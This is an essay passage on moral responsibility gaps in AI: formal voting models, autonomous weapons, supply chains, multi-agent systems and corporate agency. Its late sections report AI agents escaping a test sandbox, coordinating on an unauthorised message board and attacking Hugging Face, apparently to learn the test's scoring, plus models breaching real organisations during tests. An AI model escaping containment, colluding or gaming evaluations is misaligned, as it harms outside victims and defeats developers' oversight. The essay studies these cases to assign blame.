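Braham and van Hees also give an example of a void. Two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where, and Grand Central Station and Café Central are equally likely places. One goes to the station and the other to the café. Each helped to cause the failure to meet, but each had the same one in two chance of doing so at either place. Neither had a better option, so neither is responsible.

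Small changes to the case can remove this void. If one friend thought there was a 60 percent chance that the other would go to the station, then going there had an avoidance potential of 0.6 and going to the café only 0.4, so she would be responsible for the missed meeting if she went to the café. The void also depends on starting the analysis after the friends had forgotten to agree on a place. Either of them could have prevented the missed meeting by calling earlier to ask.

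Failures to coordinate can be much more serious than this. Braham and van Hees mention a case among Indian share-croppers that, according to the economist Samuel Bowles, is a source of poverty. Two AI companies could also fail to coordinate, for example by choosing incompatible ways for their AI agents to identify themselves. If this caused an accident, perhaps neither company would be responsible for picking the wrong system, but both could be responsible for not asking what the other was using.

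Duijf and Van De Putte use a related condition for people who have no idea how others will vote. One vote beats another if it would avoid the decision in every case where the other would, and in at least one case where the other would not. A person is responsible for a decision if a vote she could have cast beats the one she did cast. In the discursive dilemma, voting no on every criterion beats every other vote, and the committee can't invite the candidate if everyone votes this way. So if the committee does invite the candidate, at least one member is responsible, and there is no responsibility void as long as strategic voting is allowed.

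But Duijf and Van De Putte show that other procedures can still produce an outcome that no individual is responsible for. Suppose three experts advise a government on a farm policy by voting on whether it would create inequality among farmers, whether it would produce a food surplus, and whether society needs a surplus. The government adopts the policy only if the experts vote that it would create no inequality and the votes on the other two questions have the same result. All three experts say that the policy would create no inequality and would produce a surplus that society doesn't need, so the government rejects it.

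An expert had no better way to avoid the rejection than the vote she cast. She could have said that there would be no surplus, which would have helped if the other two had disagreed about the surplus and agreed that nobody needed one. But if they had disagreed about the surplus and agreed that society did need one, her false answer would have led to the rejection of a policy that her honest answer would have got accepted. The same is true for the other two experts, so no one is responsible for the rejection.

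Duijf and Van De Putte prove that this can't happen if a yes on each criterion always counts in the same direction, as in the hiring case, where it can only help the candidate. The farm example is also a poor model of blamelessness. If the experts got the facts wrong because they hadn't bothered to read the evidence, they would be to blame for that, even though no other vote had a better chance of saving the policy.

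### Voids, fragmentation or a dictator

Even if someone is responsible for an outcome, different people may be responsible for different features of it. Braham and van Hees call this fragmentation. Suppose a committee has to hire Ben, Alice or Charlie. Ben and Alice study social choice theory (the theory of how groups make decisions), and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is tied, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben.

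A member who voted for Alice is responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, because a vote for Charlie would have been less likely to contribute to that, but she isn't responsible for the hiring of a man. A member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man but not of a social choice theorist. The chair is responsible for both.

Braham and van Hees prove that when there are at least three possible outcomes, a procedure can rule out both voids and fragmentation only if it has a dictator, meaning someone who can bring about any of the outcomes whatever the others do. If a procedure has no dictator, they would rather accept fragmentation than voids, because voids could let culpable managers escape responsibility after disasters such as the 1987 ferry sinking and the gas leak in Bhopal, India.

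The theorem is less alarming than it may sound, because a procedure fails the test if even one combination of choices and beliefs, however unlikely, would lead to a void or fragmentation. Braham and van Hees also count every set of outcomes as a feature, including many that nobody cares about, although they point out that their proof doesn't use all of them.

Fragmentation is easy to imagine in an AI accident. One company might publish a dangerous model, another might remove its safeguards and a third might connect it to a power grid. If a blackout follows, each company may be responsible for a different feature of it. This gives some support to the view that people are to blame only for their own parts in a harm. But a fragmented outcome can still have someone like the chair, who is responsible for all of it, so the theorem doesn't show that nobody is ever responsible for the whole.

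### Who could have guaranteed another outcome

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use a stricter definition. A person is responsible for an outcome only if, at some point, he had a strategy that would have guaranteed a different outcome whatever anyone else did. They apply this definition to the rule for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. Only the president can authorise a launch. Two officers must then turn keys at the same moment, and the keys are 12 feet apart so that one officer can't turn both.

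If the missiles launch, all three people are responsible, because the president could have refused to authorise the launch and either officer could have refused to turn a key. But suppose the country is under nuclear attack and the president doesn't authorise a counterattack. On this definition, no one is responsible for the lack of a response. The president couldn't have guaranteed a launch, because the officers might have refused, and neither officer could have launched the missiles alone.

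Naumov and Tao call a procedure gap-free if, for each outcome it can produce, good or bad, someone is responsible. They prove that a procedure with two possible outcomes, in which everyone knows what has happened so far, is gap-free exactly when every path through it includes a point at which one person can settle the outcome either way. They call such a procedure an elected dictatorship. For example, a dean can decide a question herself or leave it to a committee of three. If she leaves it to the committee, she is still responsible for whatever it decides, because she could have decided the opposite. The committee members are not responsible, since none of them could guarantee either result.

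It's easy to see why a person who can settle the outcome closes the gap, but harder to prove that nothing else does. The main idea of the proof is to take any path through a gap-free procedure and find the earliest point at which someone, say Ann, can guarantee an outcome, say yes. If she can also guarantee no, she can settle the question. If she can't, suppose she keeps acting to guarantee yes while the others act so that she never becomes able to guarantee no. The answer will then be yes.

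Before this point, nobody could guarantee either outcome. After it, Ann can guarantee a yes but not a no, and because she can guarantee a yes, nobody else can guarantee a no. So no one is responsible for the yes, and the procedure has a responsibility gap after all.

The theorem fails if there is a third possible outcome, because one person may be able to block any particular outcome without being able to choose between the other two. The theorem also has to change if people lack information. Suppose Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob has to draw one. Bob could have avoided the short straw by drawing the other, but he didn't know which was which, so it would be unfair to hold him responsible for drawing it. For cases like this, Naumov and Tao prove only that the gap-free procedures lie between two versions of the elected dictatorship, which differ in how much the person in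 charge has to know.

### Shared responsibility as a fault and as a safeguard

Naumov and Tao have also studied the opposite problem, when several people are responsible for the same outcome. If the president vetoes a bill that Congress passed and Congress fails to override the veto, each could have guaranteed that the bill became law, so each can blame the other. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), Naumov and Tao prove that if people act in turn and know all the earlier moves, the only way to rule out such overlaps is an elected dictatorship, in which the group chooses one person to decide alone. If there are only two people, one of them must be the dictator from the start. A majority vote by secret ballot also avoids overlaps, but only because no voter can guarantee a result, so no one is responsible.

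For dangerous decisions, though, overlaps may be good. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) look for procedures in which at least a given number of agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. In their example, there are three lakes and six factories. Each factory has to dump one load of waste into one of two lakes available to it, and the fish in a lake die if it receives four loads. One AI agent controls the first three factories, and another controls the other three. Either agent can save all the fish by putting one of its loads in each lake, because the other agent's factories can add at most two loads to any lake. So if the fish in any lake die, both agents are responsible.

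Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some division of control makes at least $k$ agents responsible for every harm, then a division among only $k$ agents can do so too. They also give an efficient method for finding such a division. Here, "responsible" means only that an agent could have guaranteed safety, so it can apply even to a program that it would make no sense to blame.

### Three developers

Suppose three AI developers each have a new model and must decide at the same moment whether to release it. They know that a disaster will happen if any of them releases its model, and that nothing bad will happen if all three hold back. Seven of the eight possible combinations of choices therefore lead to disaster.

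Under Naumov and Tao's definition, no one is responsible in any of the seven cases. If developer A holds back, B or C may still proceed, so A can't guarantee safety, and the same goes for B and C. Even if A proceeds while the other two hold back, and so causes the disaster alone, it isn't responsible, because when it chose it couldn't be sure what the others would do.

Braham and van Hees's definition gives the opposite result. One release is enough for a disaster, so a developer that proceeds is a cause of it whatever the others do, and proceeding has an avoidance potential of 0. Holding back has an avoidance potential of 1 because it is never a cause. Any set of choices that ensures a disaster includes someone's decision to proceed, which is enough without the choice to hold back. Every developer that proceeded had an option with a higher avoidance potential and is therefore responsible,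 even if it was certain the other two would proceed.

The example also shows why Braham and van Hees's theorem needs at least three possible outcomes. With only disaster and safety, there is just one feature to be responsible for, so responsibility can't be fragmented. Someone is always responsible for a disaster. If all three individuals hold back, they are all responsible for the safe result, provided that each thought the others might hold back. Yet there is no dictator, since any one of them can cause a disaster but none can ensure safety alone.

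Naumov and Tao's definition has another strange consequence. If a disaster required all three developers to release, each could have guaranteed safety by holding back, so all three would be responsible. If one release is enough, no developer could have guaranteed safety alone, so none is responsible, even though this is when the disaster is easiest to cause.

A regulator could close the responsibility gap. If every release needed its approval, it could guarantee safety by refusing all three, so it would be responsible for any disaster. But no developer could guarantee safety alone, so on this definition the regulator would be the only one responsible for a disaster caused by the three companies' releases.

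Making the developers choose in turn helps only partly. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) analyses a case with the same structure, in which any one of three factories can kill the fish in a river. If A and B have held back and C proceeds, C is responsible, because it could have ensured safety. If A holds back and B proceeds, no one is responsible for the disaster. But B is responsible for the fact that no one is responsible, since if B had held back, only C could have caused a disaster, and C would then have been responsible for it. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. If A proceeds, it has third-order responsibility. They prove that when $n$ agents each act once in turn, someone always has responsibility of order $n$ or lower. For the developers, this is a roundabout argument that A shouldn't have released a model that it knew would cause a disaster.

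Whether anyone is responsible can depend on the definition. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a clemency board and the governor support it. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, imagine that both refuse at the same time and the prisoner turns out to have been innocent. Neither could have guaranteed that he would live, so neither is responsible on the strict definition. But each refusal guaranteed his death, and some logicians count that as responsibility for "seeing to it" that he died.

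The table applies these definitions, and Duijf and Van De Putte's, to the three developers when they choose at the same moment.

| A developer is responsible for the disaster if it | Only A proceeds | All three proceed |
|---|---|---|
| could have guaranteed safety | No one | No one |
| was a cause, and had an option less likely to be one | A | A, B and C |
| did something that guaranteed the disaster | A | A, B and C |
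| made a choice that another choice beats | A | A, B and C |

Three of the four definitions leave no void here. The strict definition is based on the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. (The philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed this principle in 1969 and thought it had counterexamples.) But a developer that proceeded could have held back, so it could have done otherwise. It couldn't have guaranteed that there would be no disaster, but that is a much stronger requirement.

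If people are to blame for a harm only when they could have guaranteed that it would not happen, then all ten marksmen in a firing squad must be excused, since none of them could have ensured that the prisoner lived. This type of responsibility void shows only that no one acting alone could have prevented the harm, so some of those involved may still be to blame.

The other three definitions don't settle who is to blame either. Braham and van Hees assume that people know the relevant facts about their decision and, for simplicity, treat every available alternative as reasonable. A real developer might not know that its model would cause a disaster, or might have no reasonable alternative to releasing it. Braham and van Hees's assumptions rule out both excuses, so a developer that relies on one has to show that it is true in its own case.

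## Gaps caused by autonomous machines and gaps caused by dispersed people

Formal work on responsibility voids is about which people are responsible for an outcome that their choices brought about. But an AI system can do something that nobody chose. A machine-autonomy gap arises when an AI system acts in a way that no human controlled or foresaw, and the system itself can't deserve blame. After a disaster, an AI company could use both this gap and the problem of many hands as excuses. The two are easy to confuse because both leave the victims with no one to blame, but the first comes from the system's autonomy, while the second comes from responsibility being dispersed among many people.

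### Machines that keep learning

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. An operating manual passes control of a machine from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. If you burn down your house while using a candle normally, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

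Machines that keep learning after they are sold upset this arrangement, because no manual can list what they will do. One of Matthias's examples is a set of lifts in an office tower that learn by trial and error where to wait for passengers. Such lifts can't improve without making mistakes. Suppose one leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses a meeting at great cost to her firm. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented that delay, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible. He also imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop to save battery power and then runs into a child. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

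Matthias's argument depends on how much a manufacturer has to foresee. In a footnote, he considers the reply that manufacturers can predict their machines' behavior statistically. He rejects it because knowing that 97 percent of lifts run within 1 percent of their best performance doesn't rule out errors. But blame doesn't require certainty or foresight of a particular accident. For example, a company that sells a robot dog that experiments with its gait should expect it to bump into toddlers.

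The excuse that someone didn't foresee a harm also weakens with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an early computer worm as an experiment and lost control of it when it copied itself much faster than he expected. People could reasonably debate whether he was negligent, but nobody would accept his excuse today. The Irish Times (2023) reported Matthias's view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

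When a manufacturer has tested a useful machine thoroughly and warned buyers about its limits, an injury the machine causes may just be an accident. On Himmelreich's test, a responsibility gap exists only if a person who did what the machine did would have been responsible. A lift attendant who guessed wrongly where passengers would be waiting would not deserve blame, so the learning lift doesn't leave a gap when it makes the same mistake.

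### Killer robots

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes a case that passes this test. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and shown that they want to surrender. It has not mistaken them for anyone else. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges.

Sparrow rejects three candidates for responsibility. The designers built the aircraft to make its own decisions, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The officer who sent it did not choose its targets. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer.

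Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. Otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin, and their families never learn who killed them or why. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave no one to answer for a death, but he concludes that it would be unethical to use weapons that typically do so.

Sparrow's conclusion that it is wrong to send the aircraft may undermine itself. If sending it is wrong, the officer who does so may be to blame for the deaths. But then someone can answer for them, and Sparrow's reason for thinking it wrong disappears. We can avoid this circle by asking how likely the aircraft was to commit an atrocity. If the officer should have known that it sometimes kills prisoners, sending it was reckless, whatever we think about responsibility gaps. If it was far less likely to kill prisoners than a human pilot, the officer may have done nothing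 wrong. So a machine-autonomy gap arises only when a machine does something terrible and people were right to use it.

Himmelreich (2019) argues that officers have some control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, because an officer who can't choose a weapon's targets can still decide not to deploy it. Sven Nyholm makes a related argument in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018). He treats self-driving cars and military robots as partners in a collaboration that humans start and supervise, so responsibility falls mainly on the humans. Similarly, an adult who takes a child along to rob a shop is responsible for what the child steals.

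These replies work best when someone has the job of supervising the machine. A passenger asleep in a self-driving car doesn't have that job, though the company that monitors the car and updates its software may. Being able to prevent a harm also doesn't make someone culpable for it. For example, an officer who decides whether to launch a well-tested weapon may have had good reasons to launch it.

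Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a robot does. A general, for example, could promise to explain what happened, to resign or to accept a penalty. But Da Silva notes that the philosopher David Enoch doubts that people can choose to take on blame. Accepting responsibility in advance doesn't make a general guilty if he did nothing wrong.

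### Kinds of gap, and whether they matter

Daniel Tigard denies that there is any gap to bridge once we are clear about what responsibility involves, according to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* If blame is out of place, people can still do other things that we expect of someone responsible, such as giving reasons for their decisions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) also distinguish several types of responsibility, but conclude that there are four gaps. Suppose an AI system at a benefits office wrongly stops a disabled man's payments:

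- In a culpability gap, no one deserves blame for the mistake.
- In a moral accountability gap, the caseworker doesn't understand the decision well enough to explain her part in it.
- In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get reasons from the office for what it does.
- In an active responsibility gap, the engineers don't realise what their work requires of them.

A remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI systems can make commanders more accountable because the systems can record the information they used and the options they rejected, whereas human decisions under stress have always been opaque. This is a good reply to the worry that AI decisions can't be explained, but even a perfect record of why Sparrow's aircraft bombed the prisoners wouldn't establish anyone's culpability unless it showed that the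 officer had ignored a warning.

John Danaher argued in 2022 that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. According to Da Silva's summary, his argument concerns tragic choices, where even the right decision harms someone. A doctor who has to choose which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed may feel guilty for years, but a machine would not. Danaher thinks delegating such a choice can be better than making a person bear it, even if no one is then responsible for the result. The argument doesn't help a company whose AI system did something nobody needed to do. Even in the hospital, someone has to answer for the rule the machine uses to choose.

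Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI creates too much responsibility, not too little. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame the driver, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they met that obligation. If a self-driving lorry hits someone, these people include its engineers, testers, safety consultants and users. It is impractical to hold all of them answerable, but unjust to pick out a few.

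Kiener defends a duty to explain, which he distinguishes from blame. If he is right, a hundred people might owe the victims of a harm an explanation even though no actor is culpable for it.

### Many hands in computing

People lost track of who was responsible for computers long before computers could learn. Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Many people work on each system. Programmers treat bugs as inevitable. People blame the computer or its human operator for the computer's failures. Companies claim ownership of their software while refusing liability for it.

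Nissenbaum's barrier of bugs resembles Matthias's point that learning machines inevitably make mistakes. Her answer was to establish a standard of care that distinguishes the errors careful programmers make from those only careless ones make. A similar standard could work for learning machines. Even if some errors are unavoidable, a developer can test how often they happen and decide whether the machine is fit to use.

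Supply chains have since made the problem worse. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh point out that different companies often produce, deploy and use the parts of one AI system. Each company can see only part of the chain, a limit the researchers call the "accountability horizon". David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). The engineers often thought that the questions in ethics guidelines were not theirs to answer and left them to people earlier or later in the chain.

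Suppose a hospital buys a program that decides which emergency patients to treat first. A software firm built it on another company's AI model. The model's developer assumed the software firm would test it on children's symptoms, the firm assumed the hospital would, and the hospital assumed someone already had. The program ranks a child with meningitis last and she dies. The failure was predictable, since any of the three could have found the fault in an afternoon.

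People who trust a machine too much can also fail to pass on what they know to the person who needs it. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but did not dispute the *Vincennes*' identification because they thought the ship's sophisticated defence system gave its crew better information.

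Interviews like Widder and Nafus's show what engineers believe about their duties, but those beliefs may be wrong. An engineer who has good reason to think someone else will run a test may be excused for not running it. But if he knows that people in his position usually assume someone else will, he should at least ask.

### What would close each gap

The table compares a responsibility gap caused by an autonomous machine with a case of many hands in which people failed to divide the work of preventing harm.

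| | Machine-autonomy gap | Problem of many hands |
|---|---|---|
| Which condition of blame fails? | Agency fails for the machine, and knowledge for the people around it | Often knowledge, because each person sees only a part, or wrongdoing, because nobody had the job of checking |
| Who has the excuse? | The developer and the operator, even if there is only one of each | Each contributor, for a reason that may differ from the others' |
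| Would better prediction help? | Yes, because people who can foresee the harm have a duty to prevent it | Only if the prediction reaches someone who has to act on it |
| Would clearer roles help? | Partly, by settling who must test, watch and stop the machine | Yes, because someone who skips an assigned check is at fault |
| What closes the gap? | Predictable behaviour, supervision, or a decision not to use the machine | Assigned duties, and a way to pass on information |

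Clearer roles don't help identify a culprit if everyone already has a role and performs it well. If every company in a chain meets a reasonable standard and someone still gets hurt, better instructions might have prevented the harm, but they would not have made anyone culpable for it.

*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that responsibility gaps come from how people structure delegation, not from complexity. This is right about the hospital, but the paper's evidence includes Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth, and the Golem of Jewish legend, whose makers could have given them clearer instructions. It's harder to see who should have given clearer instructions when the systems belong to several companies and each behaves well on its own.

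### When many AI agents interact

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal with limited supervision, for instance by browsing websites and running programs. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that groups of agents may cause harm, for example by colluding, that people can't necessarily predict from each agent's properties. They add that many hands make accountability hard to track in large systems of agents.

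The two kinds of gap make each other worse. A company can test its own agent, but ten agents from ten companies form 45 pairs, and no company can test most of those pairs without the others' help. If their interaction causes harm, each company can say that its agent worked properly and that it had no control over the rest. Someone, such as the operator of the platform where the agents meet, has to be responsible for how they interact, because the gap remains even if each agent's behavior by itself is predictable and each company is responsible for its own agent.

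*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers AI agents that hire people. They can already do so through the website RentAHuman, where one agent advertised for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. Krook worries that an agent could go beyond a lawful request and hire people to carry out parts of a crime. In such a case, the courier doesn't know what is in the package, the user never asked for a crime, the developer didn't foresee it, and the agent lacks a guilty mind. As with the medicines in the river, a different condition for blame is missing in each case. Krook would still make users and couriers liable for risks that are common knowledge, and those who ignore such risks may deserve blame too.

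*Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* reviewed 21 publications and found similar worries. Scholars were concerned that groups of agents can reach a result through intermediate steps that even their developers don't understand, which makes errors hard to attribute. The review did not count actual accidents.

An AI agent may have no owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship, which courts can seize when they cannot reach its owner. Courts could likewise seize the agent's money to compensate its victims, but if anyone is to blame, it is probably whoever released an agent that nobody could stop.

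### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and it acted to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose was to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

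This looks like both kinds of gap at once, since many agents did something that nobody had told them to do. But the use of 700 copies of a program in the attack didn't divide responsibility among more people. All of the copies belonged to OpenAI, which couldn't say that testing or supervising them was another company's job.

The kind of harm was foreseeable, even though OpenAI may not have imagined that the agents would set up a message board or attack Hugging Face in particular. It had given them a hacking test in a locked environment, and developers lock an environment because they suspect that something might get out. The question is therefore whether OpenAI took enough care to prevent the harm. After the attack ended, OpenAI took a week to trace it to its own agents, and Hugging Face had already announced it by then, which suggests poor monitoring. METR's finding about the purpose of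 the attack explains the agents' behaviour but does not excuse OpenAI.

OpenAI acknowledged the agents as its own, published a report on the same day as METR and the research organisation Redwood, and paused some of its training. These actions make it accountable for the incident as a company, but which of its employees deserve blame depends on what each knew about the weaknesses of the environment and whose job it was to monitor it.

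### The breaches Meta blamed on its contractor

Meta blamed breaches during AI tests in 2026 on its contractor Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. This differs from claiming a responsibility gap, because Meta was saying that someone else was culpable.

If a contractor disregards clear instructions to keep a test cut off from the internet, the contractor is at fault, and the company that hired it may not be. But if the company never asked how the contractor would isolate the test, it was careless too. A company can leave such work to a qualified contractor, but not if it has heard that the contractor's earlier work was unsafe. Blaming the contractor also doesn't rule out blaming the company. A company that blames its contractor has an interest in the outcome, so its word can't settle what happened.

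Anthropic had a similar problem. In July, it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). People set up test configurations and can check them. Anthropic later halted external cybersecurity tests, which shows that it could control whether such tests took place, even if it couldn't predict what its models would do in them.

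When a company and its contractor run a test together, the machine may behave in a way neither expected, but the more likely excuse is that each thought the other had checked the connection to the outside world. A contract that names who must check that connection before every test would remove that excuse.

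## Companies, states and industries as responsible agents

People blame OpenAI or Meta for a security breach much as they would blame a careless neighbour. If a company can deserve blame, a harm may have a culpable actor even when every employee has an excuse. But a company has no mind of its own, and it would have to meet the agency condition to deserve blame.

### What makes a group an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its surroundings to pursue those goals. Even a thermostat is a simple agent on this definition, because it registers the temperature, has a target and turns the heating on or off.

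A drug company is a complex agent. Its staff report trial results, its board sets goals, and its procedures turn these into a decision about whether to sell a drug. The decision may not match what its members think, just as a hiring committee can invite a candidate whom every member would have turned down.

The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that talk of what a group believes is only a metaphor for what its members believe. List replies that economists and scholars of international relations can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, which is a good reason to think they are agents. Critics can answer that an economist who describes a firm as maximising its profits is only simplifying what thousands of people do. Which groups count as agents remains contested, as Lewis-Martin (2022) notes in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*

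Responsibility requires more than agency, since nobody blames a thermostat even if it counts as a simple agent. Pettit requires that the agent face a significant choice, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes. List also requires that the agent have reasonable access to the information it needs. A company can meet these conditions if, for example, it has a safety committee that reviews each product and can stop its release. A company that meets them can deserve blame, as a sane adult can, but meeting them doesn't show that it has done anything wrong.

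In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit argues that companies are responsible because they are "conversable", meaning roughly that others can reason with them and hold them to their word. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) similarly lists an authorised spokesperson and the ability to make and honour commitments among the things a group agent needs.

### Covering the shortfall

Pettit's example is a 1987 ferry disaster in which the company was sloppy but no individual's fault seemed to match the loss of life. List says that if only individuals can be responsible, we end up treating the deaths as if a natural disaster had caused them. If the company is responsible too, it can bear the part of the responsibility that no individual bears.

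List warns that this is not yet an argument for blaming companies, because it may just be an unfortunate fact that nobody is responsible for some harms. He imagines a freak stampede in a town centre in which the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved properly. The crowd isn't responsible just because we would like someone to be.

The case against the ferry company therefore has to rest on what the company did. It chose how to run its ships, and it could have found out that its checks were poor and improved them. That is a good case, and it would be just as good if the ferry had reached port safely and an inquiry had found the same sloppiness.

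It is harder to tell how often a company is to blame when no individual is. Suppose a chemical plant's safety rules have built up over forty years. Each change was reasonable when a manager made it, and most of those managers are dead. Two of the rules now conflict, which causes a tank to explode. The company is at fault for never reviewing its rules as a whole, and perhaps no living person is. But if the current directors should have ordered a review, they are at fault too, and less of the blame belongs to the company alone.

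List suggests that powerful groups working in high-stakes settings should get a licence only if they can show that their procedures make them fit to be held responsible. If the ferry company wasn't fit, it should never have been allowed to run ferries. By the same reasoning, a frontier developer in which nobody had the authority to stop a dangerous release should not be allowed to build frontier models, and its lack of control would not be an excuse.

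### Objections to blaming a company

A company can't feel guilty, but it can admit a wrong, pay compensation and change its procedures. List accepts that group agents have no conscious experience, but he thinks this matters for whether they have rights of their own, not for whether they are responsible.

But if something without feelings can deserve blame, perhaps an AI system can too. List sees no conceptual reason why future robots couldn't meet his conditions. Sparrow thought it pointless to punish an autonomous aircraft because it can't suffer, but by that reasoning it would be pointless to punish companies too. Someone who wants to blame companies but not machines could say that a company contains people who understand what it did and can be ashamed of it. A sceptic will then ask why we don't just blame those people.

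Another objection is that punishing a company hurts innocent members. A fine costs shareholders money, and a receptionist may lose her job because of it. In *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, Petersson (2007) thinks that because sanctions on a group "inevitably strike individual members", we should blame a group only if we can pick out members who justly share the blame. He accepts that a sanction may be worthwhile simply because it prevents harm, but says this reason has nothing to do with guilt.

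Petersson's restriction seems too strong. Sending a mother to prison hurts her children, which may be a reason to choose another sentence, but it isn't evidence that she is innocent. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg likewise recognised arrangements in which a whole group is liable though only some members are at fault, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*.

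The most practical worry is that managers will escape blame when the company is held responsible. Thompson objected to holding only the organisation responsible, and List also thinks that individuals can be to blame alongside it. But a prosecutor who has already settled with a company has less reason to find out what its managers knew. Companies are held responsible on the grounds that individual blame falls short, but nobody can know that it does until someone has investigated the individuals, so this argument doesn't justify pursuing only the company.

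### Who qualifies in an AI race

The table applies Pettit's conditions to four things that people might hold responsible for an AI disaster.

| | Does it face a significant choice? | Can it judge the options? | Does it control which one it takes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Yes, such as whether to release a model | Yes, through its tests, safety staff and board | Yes, though rivals affect what each option costs |
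| State | Yes, such as whether to regulate developers | Yes, through its ministries, courts and parliament | Mostly, but less if its branches disagree |
| AI industry | Only its members do | Not as a whole | No |
| The race | No, because it is a situation | No | No |

Frontier developers plausibly qualify as group agents. They publish rules for judging their own models, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the 2026 employees' letter as companies. OpenAI's pauses show that it can stop some of its work when it decides to. A developer whose founder overrules everyone else may be less of a group agent, but then most of the blame belongs to the founder.

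A developer or a state might reply that the right choice would demand too much of it. In *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins argues that the obligations of states and businesses are never too demanding. In particular, she denies that an obligation asks too much of a group merely because it frustrates the group's deep preferences. If she is right, a company can't excuse itself just by saying that a pause would end its hopes of leading the industry. It could still try to justify continuing by arguing that pausing alone would do no good, since that argument doesn't depend on how demanding a pause would be.

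The AI industry has no procedure for making collective decisions, and nobody can make promises for all of it. A trade association might be an agent, but it could do only what its members let it do. The AI race is more like List's stampede, something that companies and states take part in. Saying that the race caused a disaster doesn't establish who is to blame.

The problem of many hands recurs among group agents. A company may be to blame even if every engineer in it has an excuse, but if every company in an industry has an excuse, there may be no larger agent to hold responsible. A government could be that agent if all the companies were in its territory, because it could stop them all. If they are in several countries, the governments may be in the same position as the companies, each saying that it can't stop the others.

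### Blame for failing to organise

The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even an unorganised crowd can be to blame for not acting as a group. Schmid (2016) discusses a version of her main example in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*. A few strangers in a subway car see a bully beating someone up. He is stronger than any of them, but two of them together could stop him. Nobody has to fight him alone, but if nobody does anything, we would blame the passengers for not joining forces. Held also thought that people in such a crowd may be to blame for not organising themselves, even if none of them is to blame for the group's failure to act.

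Held claimed that if a random collection of people is responsible for a failure, every member is responsible to some degree. Schmid objects that one passenger in such a group may have called the police and asked everyone for help, while the others refused. She did all she could and deserves no blame. Schmid concludes that the passengers still failed as a group, but that the blame passes to those who refused. It would be simpler to say that each person who refused is to blame for refusing, but either way somebody is culpable.

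Petersson also reports an objection from the philosopher Stanley Bates, that the people in Held's examples can already discuss what to do, so they aren't completely unorganised. This would be a problem if we wanted to blame ten million subscribers who have never met, but it doesn't help frontier developers avoid blame, because their leaders know each other and sign the same public statements.

Schmid also describes a harder case from the philosopher Sara Rachel Chant. Three gunmen hold each other at gunpoint while a child nearby dies of thirst. They could save the child if each gave up his last sip of water, but anyone who lowers his gun may be shot. Chant thinks none of them is individually responsible for the death, although they are responsible together.

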